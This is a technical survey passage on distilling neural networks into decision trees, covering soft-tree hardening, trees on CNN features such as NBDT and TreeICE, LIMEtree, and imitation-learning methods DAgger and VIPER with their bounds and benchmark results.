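The method also depends on MNIST's digits being centred and similar in size, which puts the gap in a 3 on roughly the same pixels every time. In a photograph, a car can appear anywhere and at any size, so a pixel that shows its door in one picture may show sky in another. A pale car on a dark road and a dark car on snow can give weighted sums of opposite sign. Because a soft tree's filters are tied to fixed pixels, a tree on raw pixels would need separate tests for many positions, sizes and backgrounds, whereas a convolutional network can detect the same shape in different places with one filter. Frosst and Hinton reported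 no results on photographs. Trees for photo collections such as CIFAR-10 often take features computed by a network as input instead of pixels, as Li and colleagues describe.

Controllers usually avoid this problem, because the pole's angle is always the same entry in the input. Games are somewhere in between. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a deep network's policy for the Mario AI benchmark, a platform game, into soft trees of fixed depth. They inspected the filters to see which input features led to which action probabilities. Deeper trees came closer to the network's performance but were harder to interpret, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

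The Mario filters show which parts of the scene matter, but not what those parts must contain. For this reason, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, distilled a Mario policy into if-then rules. Nowé (2025), in *When RL and Control meet*, gives one such rule: if one grid cell holds a brick and another holds a red coin, go right.

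### Hardening a soft tree

Each test in a soft tree is a weighted sum of every input. Hardening converts the soft tree into an ordinary decision tree and can involve two separate changes.

The first change replaces each sigmoid with a yes-or-no test at p = 0.5, and each leaf's distribution with its most probable class. The tests remain oblique. In the cart-pole example, the sums at the root and the next test are 0.6 and 1.0. Both are positive, so the state takes the "yes" branch twice and the tree still pushes right. But the result can differ from the soft tree's. Suppose the root gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and the next test on that side splits evenly, so each leaf there has probability 0.275. If a leaf on the "no" side has probability 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, it is the most probable leaf and the soft tree uses it, but the hard tree takes the "yes" branch at the root and can't reach it.

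The second change keeps a single variable in each test. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) keeps the variable with the largest weight and divides the threshold by that weight. In the example, 0.5θ + 0.4ω > 0 becomes θ > 0, which is false at θ = −2. The state now goes to the "no" side, where 0.2θ + 0.3ω − 0.4 > 0 becomes ω > 1.33, which is true. The leaf it reaches stores a 40% probability of pushing right, so the hardened tree pushes left, although the soft tree correctly pushed right.

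Units also affect this choice. If ω were measured in radians per second instead of degrees per second, its weight at the root would be 22.9 instead of 0.4, and the same soft tree would harden into a test on ω. Comparing weights therefore requires inputs on comparable scales. The rule as printed also compares signed weights, so it would choose a weight of 0.1 over a weight of −5 unless the program takes absolute values.

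Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, measured the first change, which they call freezing, on its own. They trained soft trees, each with 63 tests, on 10,000 artificial points with two variables and four classes. The temperature T of their sigmoid is 1/β in Frosst and Hinton's notation. They kept T fixed for some trees and annealed it for others, lowering it during training.

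| Temperature in training | Soft tree accuracy | Frozen tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Falling from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Falling from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

At a low temperature, the soft tests are almost yes-or-no, so freezing changes little. But a tree that starts at 0.01 learns badly because its sigmoids are nearly flat everywhere except at the threshold. Starting at a temperature of 1 and cooling gradually avoids this problem, and freezing then lowered performance by just 0.05 percentage points.

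Moayyedi and Yang then trained a soft tree directly by reinforcement learning to choose yearly maintenance for steel bridge girders. After freezing and pruning, the tree had one oblique test left. It selects lighter maintenance if at least roughly 68% to 71% of the girder length is in the best condition, and repair if not. The average lifetime cost rose from 1,577 to 1,594 units, compared with 1,541 for a neural network. The increase is small, but a tree is easy to harden when the task needs only one test.

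### Losses from hardening in control

Silva and colleagues measured both changes together on four tasks. They trained their trees by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, so the drop in return comes from hardening alone. They tried both balanced trees and rule lists, in which every "yes" leads straight to a leaf. For comparison, they trained a neural network on each task and fitted a conventional decision tree to the recorded decisions of the best model.

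| Task | Soft tree → hardened | Soft rule list → hardened | Network | Conventional tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 → 499.5 | 500 → 414.4 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 → −88 | 84.5 → −78.4 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 → −36.4 | −32.3 → −39.8 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II skirmish | 6.6 → 4.2 | 11.3 → 0.7 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

Hardening had a negligible effect on the balanced tree's performance on cart-pole. On lunar lander, where the controller has to land a small spacecraft, the soft tree did better than the network, but the hardened tree did far worse. The lunar lander figures don't support Silva and colleagues' description of their hardened trees as competitive with the best network. The StarCraft rule list had the highest return of any model on its task before hardening, but lost almost all of it afterward.

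Even so, every hardened tree did better than the conventional tree fitted to recorded decisions. This is weaker evidence for soft trees than it looks, because the hardened trees came from soft trees trained on the reward, while the conventional trees were trained by imitation. In the mountain-car experiment of Dahlin and colleagues, conventional trees matched the network without any soft stage, and soft trees deeper than 7 had more parameters than the network. Mountain car has only two state variables, though, which makes it an easier case for axis-aligned tests. Methods that directly optimise an axis-aligned tree need no hardening step.

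Soft trees also vary from one training run to the next. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) trained trees to imitate policies for cart-pole, lunar lander and mountain car, with five runs per setting. Trees imitating the same policy could differ markedly in structure and in the variables they relied on, so they concluded that imitation was a less reliable way to interpret a policy than training a tree on the task itself. Their own design chains two soft trees: the first computes a few intermediate quantities, which the second uses in its tests. This can save space. For example, a hand-written lunar lander controller calculates a target angle and a target hover value and then acts on them, but a plain tree has to repeat the same group of tests on several branches to do this.

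Training all the tests at once contributes to this instability, because a small change near the root alters which inputs every test below it receives. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, therefore went back to growing the tree one test at a time. Their work follows *Distill2Explain* (2024), which distilled home-energy controllers into soft trees. Their teacher is a network that takes the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature as input, and picks one of five power levels for a heat pump. Its reward penalises discomfort and electricity cost.

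The algorithm trains the root by gradient descent on all the recorded states and divides them between the two branches. It then finds the leaf whose distribution differs most from the teacher's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the distributions P and Q are equal. It turns that leaf into a new test, trained only on the states that reach it, and keeps earlier tests fixed. It repeats this until the tree has its full number of tests. Some branches can therefore grow deeper than others, as in TREPAN.

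Van Puyvelde and colleagues compared these asymmetric trees with full soft trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests, training on two months of simulated data and testing on 14 further days. Given enough tests, the asymmetric trees had average daily rewards closer to the teacher's than full trees of the same size did. After training, the researchers used the largest-weight rule to harden both kinds. The paper shows only one set of rewards for each tree, rather than rewards before and after hardening, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap to the teacher comes from hardening and how much from imperfect imitation.

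## Trees built on the internal features of image classifiers

The usual way around the pixel problem is to let the tree test quantities that the network has already computed. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, write the network as

f(x) = g(F(x))

Here F turns the picture x into a list of features, and g turns the features into a class. In a convolutional network such as VGG16, F consists of the convolutional layers and g of the fully connected layers at the end. Each feature is the output of one neuron, which can respond to a wheel or a beak even when the pixels differ from picture to picture. The tree takes the features as input and imitates only g.

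### Sparse tests on thousands of features

An ordinary decision tree can be large and much less accurate than the network even when it uses the network's features instead of pixels. Hada and colleagues trained VGG16 on 16 ImageNet classes, with 1,000 training and 200 test images per class, and took 8,192 features from its last convolutional layer. A CART tree fitted to these features grew to 1,381 nodes and misclassified 21.2% of the test images, compared with 6.79% for the network. The evidence for a class lies in groups of features, which axis-aligned splits can't combine because they each test only one feature.

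Their own trees use oblique splits in which most weights are zero. The training method, Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), starts with a complete tree of fixed depth and random weights, then works through it from the bottom level to the top:

1. Each leaf takes the most common class among the training pictures that reach it.
2. For each picture that reaches a test, TAO checks which branch currently leads to the better prediction, and labels the picture "left" or "right" accordingly.
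3. It fits the weights of the test to these labels by logistic regression, with a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero.
4. It repeats the whole sweep (40 times in these experiments) and then removes branches that no picture reaches.

Unlike CART, TAO can therefore correct an early test after later ones have changed. A larger λ gives a tree that uses fewer features:

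| Classifier on the VGG16 features | Nodes | Features used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16's own final layers | – | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 0.01 | 51 | 4,423 | 7.62% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 1 | 39 | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 33 | 31 | 408 | 9.56% |
| CART tree | 1,381 | 619 | 21.2% |

The tree with λ = 33 has one leaf per class, and its branches seem to group classes by the backgrounds of their pictures. Container ships and speedboats share a branch with killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs, while goldfish, which appear in bowls in the training pictures, have their own branch. Hada and colleagues infer that the network may misclassify an object in an unusual place, such as an eagle on a road, but did not test this.

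They trained the trees on the true labels instead of the network's outputs, and argue that the two are equivalent because the network makes almost no errors on the training pictures. They show the agreement between tree and network as a grid of classes rather than as one fidelity figure, but the error rates of the tree and the network set bounds on fidelity. For the tree with λ = 1, fidelity on the test pictures is between 85.3% and 98.9%. On MNIST, a 27-node tree on 800 features of a small network called LeNet5 had an error of 1.67%, compared with 0.61% for the network, which puts fidelity between 97.7% and 98.9%. The best TAO tree on raw MNIST pixels had 75 nodes and an error of 5.69%, so using the network's features made the tree smaller and more accurate.

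### Object parts and concept vectors

A reader can't tell what a test on neurons 112, 3,040 and 7,561 means, even though the test is short. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, therefore modify and retrain the network before building the tree. They add a loss term that trains each filter in the top convolutional layer to respond at a single place in the picture, or nowhere if the part it detects is missing. The filters come to respond to parts such as heads or feet without labelled parts in the training data. Zhang and colleagues then give each filter the name of a part.

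The layers above these filters are ReLU layers, so for any one picture the score y of a category is close to a linear function of the filter strengths:

y ≈ g · x + b

In this formula, x lists how strongly each filter responds, and g is the gradient of the score, which measures how much the score rises as each filter's response increases. Multiplying a filter's response by its gradient gives its contribution to the prediction. Gradients differ between pictures because different pictures activate different ReLU units. For example, a standing bird may get its score mainly from head filters, and a flying bird from wing filters.

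The algorithm starts with a separate leaf for each training picture of the category, which holds that picture's g. It repeatedly merges two nodes under a new parent, whose weights follow the average direction of the gradients below it and use only some of the filters. It chooses each merge to best balance having fewer nodes against the loss in telling the category apart from other pictures. The finished tree has a few general reasons near the root and increasingly specific ones below. To explain a new picture, the algorithm computes its g and moves down from the root, each time to the child whose weights point most nearly in the same direction as g.

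This tree cannot work without the network, because it needs the network's gradient to choose a branch. The survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) accordingly describes it as a tool for explaining predictions and not for classification. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four networks and three collections of animal pictures, with each network trained to tell one category from random images. These are the averages for VGG-16 on a collection with 30 animal categories, where the network's own accuracy was 96.7%:

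| Level of the tree | Nodes at that level | Match with filter contributions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% |
| Leaves | one per training picture | 1.00 | 87.8% |

The match is 1 if a node gives every filter the same contribution as the picture's own gradient does. The second level is the only one a person could easily read, and its match is 0.23. Its nodes give the common reasons for a category and leave out most of the detail of any one prediction. Accuracy decreases at deeper levels of the tree because the algorithm summarises pictures of the category and makes little use of other pictures.

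Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, object that this method requires retraining the network, and that nobody had tested the trees on users. Their own method, TreeICE, leaves the network unchanged. It records the activations of the last convolutional layer in a matrix A, with one row for each location in each picture and one column for each channel. It then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

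A ≈ S × D

Each row of D is a concept, a fixed mixture of channels, and S gives the strength of each concept at each location. If the concepts are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), a location with activations (4, 2, 3) contains two units of the first and one of the second. No entry is negative, so one concept can't cancel another. TreeICE averages each concept's strength over each picture and fits a CART tree to these averages, with the network's predictions as labels. To show what a concept represents, it displays the five pictures in which the concept is strongest and highlights the matching region, such as a yellow body or a blue-black eye.

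Mutahar and Miller compared the tree with a linear surrogate that uses the same concepts, as explanations of a ResNet50 trained on bird photographs. They varied the number of species from 4 to 14 and the number of concepts from 5 to 30. The tree's average fidelity, the share of test pictures on which it agreed with the network, was 78.7%, and the linear surrogate's was 88.9%. Accuracy on the true species was almost the same as fidelity, at 78.7% for the tree and 88.5% for the linear surrogate, while the network reached 97.8%. The linear surrogate has an advantage because it takes its weights from the network's last layer. But with only five concepts, its fidelity fell to 20% or less in the worst cases, while the tree's stayed above 50%.

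In a study with 70 participants, half saw trees and half saw linear explanations, each covering four species. Participants then predicted which species the network would choose for a new picture. Those with trees were right 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the others, and were more confident. They also rated their explanations higher on all five questions about quality, although only two differences were statistically significant. People therefore learned more from the type of surrogate with the lower average fidelity. However, that average includes results for up to 14 species, and both surrogates matched the network best with four. The trees in the study were therefore probably more faithful than the 78.7% average.

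### When the tree becomes the model

*NBDT* (2020), by Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, also builds a tree on network features, but this tree makes the predictions itself. The name stands for "neural-backed decision tree". The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector per class, and multiplying this vector by the features gives the score of the class. NBDT groups the most similar vectors step by step into a tree with one class per leaf, and gives each inner node the average of the weight vectors below it. For a new picture, the scores of a node's children determine the probability of each branch. The tree then picks the most probable leaf, as a soft tree does.

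Wan and colleagues then retrain the network with an extra loss term that penalizes errors in the path probabilities. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet18 network. CIFAR-100 is a photo collection with 100 classes, and TinyImageNet is one with 200.

| Data set | Original network | Ordinary tree on its features | NBDT without the extra loss | NBDT with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 93.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
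| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 64.45% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 52.09% | 45.51% | 64.23% |

On the full ImageNet dataset, NBDT reached 76.60% accuracy using a stronger network, which alone scored 77.23%. A tree can therefore classify photographs about as well as a network if the features suit it. But with 100 or more classes, NBDT matches the network only after training with the extra loss has adapted the features to the tree. Without that loss, the tree would be a poor surrogate. NBDT's accuracy is not evidence that the original network classifies images through a similar hierarchy.

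Wan and colleagues also tested whether the tree helps people notice errors. Each participant saw three pictures, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to use the explanations to identify the error. Participants gave 237 right answers out of 600 with NBDT's sequence of decisions and 87 with heat maps of important pixels. Guessing would give about 200, so the tree helped only a little and the heat maps misled people. One reason the tree did not help more is that participants did not see its final decision, where about 37% of its errors occur.

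In another test, participants classified heavily blurred pictures with suggestions from both models. They followed NBDT in 52% of their answers, although it was right in only 30% of cases. Wan and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, but it is a risk for someone who has to decide when to overrule a model.

### What the features leave unexplained

All of these trees start from features that the convolutional layers have already computed, so they describe only the network's last steps. A test on a "yellow body" concept does not show how the network finds yellow bodies, or whether it would mistake a yellow leaf for one. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that working out what such groups of features encode is an open research problem.

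A person can name a feature and then check both its effect and its name. Hada and colleagues checked effects by changing features inside the network. VGG16's features are never negative, because they come from ReLU units, and the constants in the tree's tests are practically zero. Suppose a test sends a picture to the right when 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ ≥ 0. A picture with z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1 gives 1.8 and goes right. Setting z₁ to 0 changes the sum to −0.6, so the picture goes left, as does every other picture in which z₂ is above zero. Repeating this at each test on a path forces pictures into the leaf at its end.

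This result is certain for the tree. Hada and colleagues then made the same changes to the features in VGG16, without touching its weights. For each of the 16 classes, the altered network assigned almost every picture to the chosen class. The changes depended on only about 200 of the 8,192 features. A milder change, meant to stop the network from predicting a particular class, worked well for some classes and less well for others. When they switched off every feature that the tree did not use, the network classified as well as before.

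These results are about the network as well as its surrogate, which is rare in studies of surrogate trees. They show that the features the tree selected can control the network's prediction. However, setting 200 features to zero can produce combinations that no photograph would, so the network may use these features differently on ordinary pictures.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on object parts. They switched off all the filters for one part, measured the drop in the network's score, and compared it with the tree's estimate. For bird pictures, the estimates from the second level of the tree had an average error across the breast, forehead, nape and tail of 1.3% of the average score.

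A node's name is harder to check than its effect. NBDT names its inner nodes using WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, by finding the most specific term that covers all the classes below. A node above "cat" and "dog" becomes "mammal". But the node may respond to something WordNet has no entry for, such as "things seen against the sky". Wan and colleagues tested some names on classes that the network had never seen. The node named "animal or vehicle", from a tree trained on CIFAR-10, put 74.8% of pictures from 71 new classes on the correct side, compared with 66.1% for the original network, so the name fits better than chance but imperfectly.

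TreeICE's concept names come from the five pictures in which each concept is strongest. The threshold in a CART test usually lies among moderate values, and pictures near it may look different from those five. Study participants successfully predicted the network's output, which suggests that the displayed concepts were useful, but nobody altered the concepts in the network to see whether its predictions changed.

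*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) also covers more of the network, by following the computation through several layers. It sorts the activations at each chosen layer into a few clusters and describes an image by the sequence of clusters it passes through. A random forest then predicts the network's output from that sequence alone. On a task with five hair colours, the forest agreed with the network on 90% of images. That fidelity is for a whole forest, so a single readable tree trained on the same paths might do worse.

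Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested the method on a network they had deliberately trained to rely on a misleading cue. It learned to tell cats from dogs on pictures that usually had a red patch for cats and a blue patch for dogs. Its accuracy was 96.5% with these patches but 54% when the patch colours were random. Clusters at four layers allowed 24 possible paths, and nearly all of 10,000 pictures followed just three of them. One path contained 4,578 pictures, of which 4,576 had a blue patch, including about 50 cats. The paths thus revealed the network's reliance on patches at several depths. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also applied the method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and used a language model to name the concepts that distinguish similar paths. But the clusters show which activations occur together, and they point out that such correlations do not establish causes inside the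 network.

### A tree around one image

A tree can cover the entire network, from pixels to output, if it has to explain only one picture. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, build on LIME, a popular method that fits a linear formula to a model's behaviour near a single input. LIMEtree replaces the formula with a regression tree and works as follows:

1. It divides the picture into d segments and describes any partly covered version by d digits, with 1 for a visible segment and 0 for a covered one.
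2. It draws many such patterns at random, produces the corresponding pictures and records the network's class probabilities for each.
3. It gives more weight to patterns that are closer to the original picture.
4. It fits trees of increasing depth until one matches the network's probabilities closely enough.

Each leaf holds the probabilities of several classes, so the same tree can be used to explain why the picture is classified as a husky and why it isn't classified as a wolf, whereas LIME needs a separate formula for each class.

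Perfect fidelity is possible here because d segments can be visible or covered in only 2^d patterns. Each internal node tests whether one segment is visible. A complete tree of depth d tests each segment once on every path, so exactly one pattern reaches each of its 2^d leaves (eight leaves for three segments). If each leaf stores the network's output for its pattern, the tree matches the network on every pattern. The match requires a fixed rule for covering segments, such as painting them black, so that each pattern corresponds to exactly one picture.

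A tree with one leaf for every pattern of covered segments is a lookup table. For Sokol and Flach's example, a dog picture with 11 segments, it would have 2,048 leaves. They therefore allow smaller trees and correct them afterwards. For each leaf, they take the pattern with the fewest covered segments, run the network on that picture and store the result in the leaf. A tree of depth 3 then has eight leaves with 256 patterns each, and is guaranteed to match the network on one pattern per leaf. Sokol and Flach call this perfect fidelity for explanations that come from the tree's structure, such as "covering this segment changes the class". The guarantee does not cover the other 2,040 patterns or other pictures.

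The explanation also depends on how the method covers a segment. The network gave the dog picture an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. When Sokol and Flach covered all segments but one with their average colours, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%, and "Siberian husky" became the most probable class. A complete tree would reproduce either set of outputs perfectly, but the two trees would explain the same prediction differently.

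Later work has also changed the type of tree. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses LIME with trees that have soft splits and are trained by gradient descent.

### Questions arranged in a tree

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in words, so a tree for them can consist of plain questions. In *Decomposing Visual Classification*, Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a tree improves classification compared with having the model pick directly from a list of all classes. A language model wrote a tree for each data set, and a person corrected it. The tree for German traffic signs starts with the shape of the sign and has up to 16 levels for 43 classes. At each node, the vision-language model receives the picture, one question and a list of answers, and its answer determines the next question.

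| Data set | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, tree | Qwen-VL Max, direct | Qwen-VL Max, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 65.97% | 50.10% | 39.88% | 22.89% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91.50% | 34.60% | 94.40% | 29.30% |
| Everyday objects (MSCOCO) | 69.27% | 44.81% | 71.03% | 38.79% |

On CIFAR-10, GPT-4o scored 87.9% with the direct prompt and 76.0% with the tree. A third model, Llama 3.2, also did worse with the tree. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these accuracies are out of date.

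When GPT-4o was told the name of a traffic sign, it answered 98.2% of the questions on the correct path as the tree required, so the failure did not come from a lack of knowledge about the classes. But without the name, one wrong answer near the root is enough to rule out the right class. A model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets through 5 questions without an error 77% of the time and through 16 questions only 44% of the time. Some trees were also faulty. In one, the question about a pedestrian came before the question about a pedestrian with a child, so every sign with a child ended up in the wrong class. Adding the earlier questions and answers to the prompt generally lowered accuracy further.

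Elmansoury and colleagues imposed these trees on the models, whereas a surrogate tree is extracted from a model's behaviour. The experiment measures how well a model follows a given sequence of questions, so the poor results do not show how faithfully a fitted tree could copy the model's direct answers. Testing that would require recording those answers for many pictures, fitting a tree to them and measuring how well the tree agrees with the model on new pictures.

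## Extracting a tree from a policy with discrete actions

When a tree controls a system, its actions affect its next inputs, so training it only to copy a network's recorded actions is not enough. In pole balancing, for example, a push the wrong way may make the pole lean further than it ever did under the network. The tree has no training examples for that lean, so its next push is little better than a guess, and the pole may lean further still.

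### How errors accumulate

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits. At each step, the student has on average a probability of at most ε of making its first mistake, and it may then pay the full cost at every later step. Over the whole episode, the extra cost is at most

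T²ε

In a 200-step episode, a disagreement in one state out of a thousand can therefore reduce the score by up to 40 points out of 200. Doubling the episode length T quadruples this limit. The limit is tight, because in some problems the loss grows with the square of T.

In a kart-racing game, a person drove around a track floating in space, and a linear controller learned to steer from the game images. Training on more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The student often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because it had no example of what to do there.

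### Labelling the states that the student visits

DAgger ("Dataset Aggregation"), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects the missing examples. The teacher controls the system in the first round, and the algorithm fits a student to its actions. From then on the student controls the system, so the states it reaches reflect its own mistakes. The teacher labels each of these states with the action it would have taken. DAgger adds the labelled states to the earlier ones, fits a new student to them all and repeats. At the end it keeps the student that does best in validation. A trained network is a convenient teacher because it can label any number of states with very little computation, while a human driver would tire.

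After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger student no longer fell off the kart track. In Mario, the student travelled an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The average rose to 3,030 when the teacher also controlled some of the steps in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues suggest this is because a student playing alone often gets Mario stuck, which fills the early data with near-identical states.

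The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of T with a number u:

return lost ≤ u · T · ε + a constant

Here u is the most points that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards, and ε is now the best single student's disagreement with the teacher on all the states that the successive students visited. If the teacher can undo any mistake within five steps, u is about 5, and with T = 200 and ε = 0.001 the loss is at most about 1 point plus the constant. But if one wrong push lets the pole fall, the rest of the episode's points are lost, so u is close to T and the limit is about 40 again.

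The proof relies on a "no-regret" property, meaning that over many rounds the successive students do nearly as well on average as the best single student chosen in hindsight. At least one student must therefore do well on the states it visits itself.

### When the student cannot match the teacher

More recent theory has narrowed the case for DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the T² penalty comes from how the student learns. If the student minimises the logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the teacher's action) and uses the same rule at every step, the return it loses grows only in proportion to T, even if it learns only from recorded data. Without further assumptions, querying the teacher during training can't improve on this.

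The result assumes that some student in the permitted class reproduces the teacher exactly. A huge tree might do that, but a tree with 15 tests almost never can. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study students that cannot avoid some mistakes, and argue that such a student must interact with the system to find out which mistakes are harmful. They also point out that a weak student may be unable to carry out the rest of the teacher's plan, a problem DAgger does not solve. For example, a robot arm might bring a peg to a hole but lack the dexterity to insert it. The teacher's label can then be a bad choice for a small tree, which might do better with a cruder plan.

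Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, identify another benefit of interaction. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the teacher along the student's own episodes and needs a model that can represent the teacher's Q-function, which may be simpler than the teacher's policy. They prove that no method limited to recorded episodes can succeed under this assumption alone. In their experiments, OVI outperformed DAgger and a value-based method that used only recorded data, and its lead was largest when the student network was much smaller than the teacher. The students were networks, not trees, but the finding favours combining interaction with information about values. VIPER had done this more simply for trees in 2018 by taking the Q-function directly from the teacher.

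### VIPER's loop and weights

DAgger counts every disagreement equally. A small tree can't avoid disagreements, so it should have them where they do little harm. VIPER therefore gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s, and the second term is the return from taking the worst action in s and then following the teacher. In the cart-pole example from the first section, the weight is about 0 when the pole stands upright and 300 − 3 = 297 when it is falling.

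Each round of VIPER has five steps:

1. Run the latest tree for a number of episodes (in the first round, run the teacher).
2. Label every visited state with the teacher's action and add it to the collection.
3. Compute the weight of each state from the teacher's Q-function.
4. Draw a new training set from the whole collection, choosing states with probability proportional to their weights.
5. Fit a tree to this set with CART.

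After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that performed best in cross-validation.

Resampling by weight in step 4 means that CART itself needs no changes. Suppose the collection has 990 nearly upright states with a weight of 1 each and 10 falling states with a weight of 297 each. The falling states make up 1% of the collection but carry 2,970 of the 3,960 units of weight, so they fill about 75% of the new training set. CART chooses tests that produce the purest groups, so it now favors tests that get the falling states right.

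When a teacher learns action probabilities and has no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-values with the logarithms of those probabilities. The weight is then the logarithm of the ratio of the highest action probability to the lowest. It is 0 if the teacher gives each push a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 if the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001. This weight measures how strongly the teacher prefers one action, which does not necessarily reflect how much a mistake reduces the return.

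### What the bound promises, and for which students

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for Q-DAgger, the general form of their algorithm:

return lost ≤ T · ε_w + a constant (up to logarithmic factors)

DAgger's factor u no longer appears in the bound, but it still has an effect through ε_w, which counts each disagreement in proportion to the weight of its state. Suppose a task has 200 steps, one wrong push can lose the whole return, so u = 200, and the student disagrees with the teacher in 1% of states. DAgger's bound allows a loss of 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, which is more than the whole return. If all the disagreements occur in states where the worst push loses one point, the new bound is 200 × 0.01 × 1 = 2. If they all occur in critical states, it is 400 again. How much the new bound improves on DAgger's therefore depends on how accurate the student is in critical states.

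Neither bound covers decision trees. The proofs need a loss that is convex in the student's parameters, meaning that a search can't get stuck in a low point that isn't the lowest. Linear students can satisfy this condition. A tree's loss isn't convex because it changes in jumps as thresholds move, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no online learning algorithm for trees has the guarantees DAgger requires. Refitting CART on all the data in each round is therefore a heuristic, and the support for using VIPER with trees is experimental.

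### A chain where agreement misleads

Bastani and colleagues use a game on a row of positions to illustrate the difference between counting mistakes and weighing them. For k = 9, the positions run from −9 to 9, the player starts at 0 and the time limit is T = 3(k + 1) = 30 steps. Moving down from position −8 leads to a reward of 30. Position 9, at the right-hand end, gives a reward of 30 − α, where α is between 0 and 1, and position −9 gives no reward. Taking an action that isn't available in a position, such as "down" anywhere except at −8, ends the episode.

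The teacher walks left to −8 and goes down. The student has to choose between two simple policies, "always left" and "always right":

| Policy | Return | Disagreement (the paper's count) | Disagreement before the episode ends | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Always right | 30 − α | 29 in 30 | 9 in 10 | α/30 |

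"Always left" matches the teacher everywhere except at −8, where it walks past the way down and so earns nothing. "Always right" almost always does the opposite of the teacher, yet earns nearly the maximum reward. The paper counts disagreements out of 30 steps, but both policies finish after 10, so the fourth column gives the stricter count. By either count, choosing the student that agrees more with the teacher would select "always left", despite its zero reward.

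The last column uses V(s) − Q(s, a) for the action a that the student takes. The average of this loss over the states the student visits, multiplied by T, equals the lost return. The loss is 30 at position −8 for "always left" and α at position 8 for "always right", because the player still has time to turn back before reaching that position.

VIPER's weights are cruder because they use the worst action instead of the student's own. In this chain, "down" ends the episode with no reward in every position from −7 to 8, and so does "left" at −8. All these positions have a weight of 30, so resampling changes nothing and VIPER would still choose "always left". The example supports weighting mistakes by how much reward they lose, but it also shows that the version of the loss VIPER can pass to CART differs from the exact loss.

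### Small trees for Pong and cart-pole

The weights nevertheless made a large difference in the 2018 experiments. In the Atari game Pong, the score runs from −21 to 21. The teacher was a deep Q-network with a perfect score of 21. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees with VIPER and with plain DAgger, at maximum depths from 4 to 16, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
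|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

For a perfect score of 21, the VIPER tree was about a tenth of the size of the DAgger tree. Both methods needed a much larger tree to score 21 than to score 20, with VIPER needing six times as many nodes.

For cart-pole, a tree with 3 nodes (one test and two leaves) was enough to reach the maximum return of 200 while moving the cart to the right. Fitted Q-iteration, which trained a tree policy without a pretrained teacher, reached only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes. VIPER's trees were also small enough to make it practical to prove safety, robustness and stability properties.

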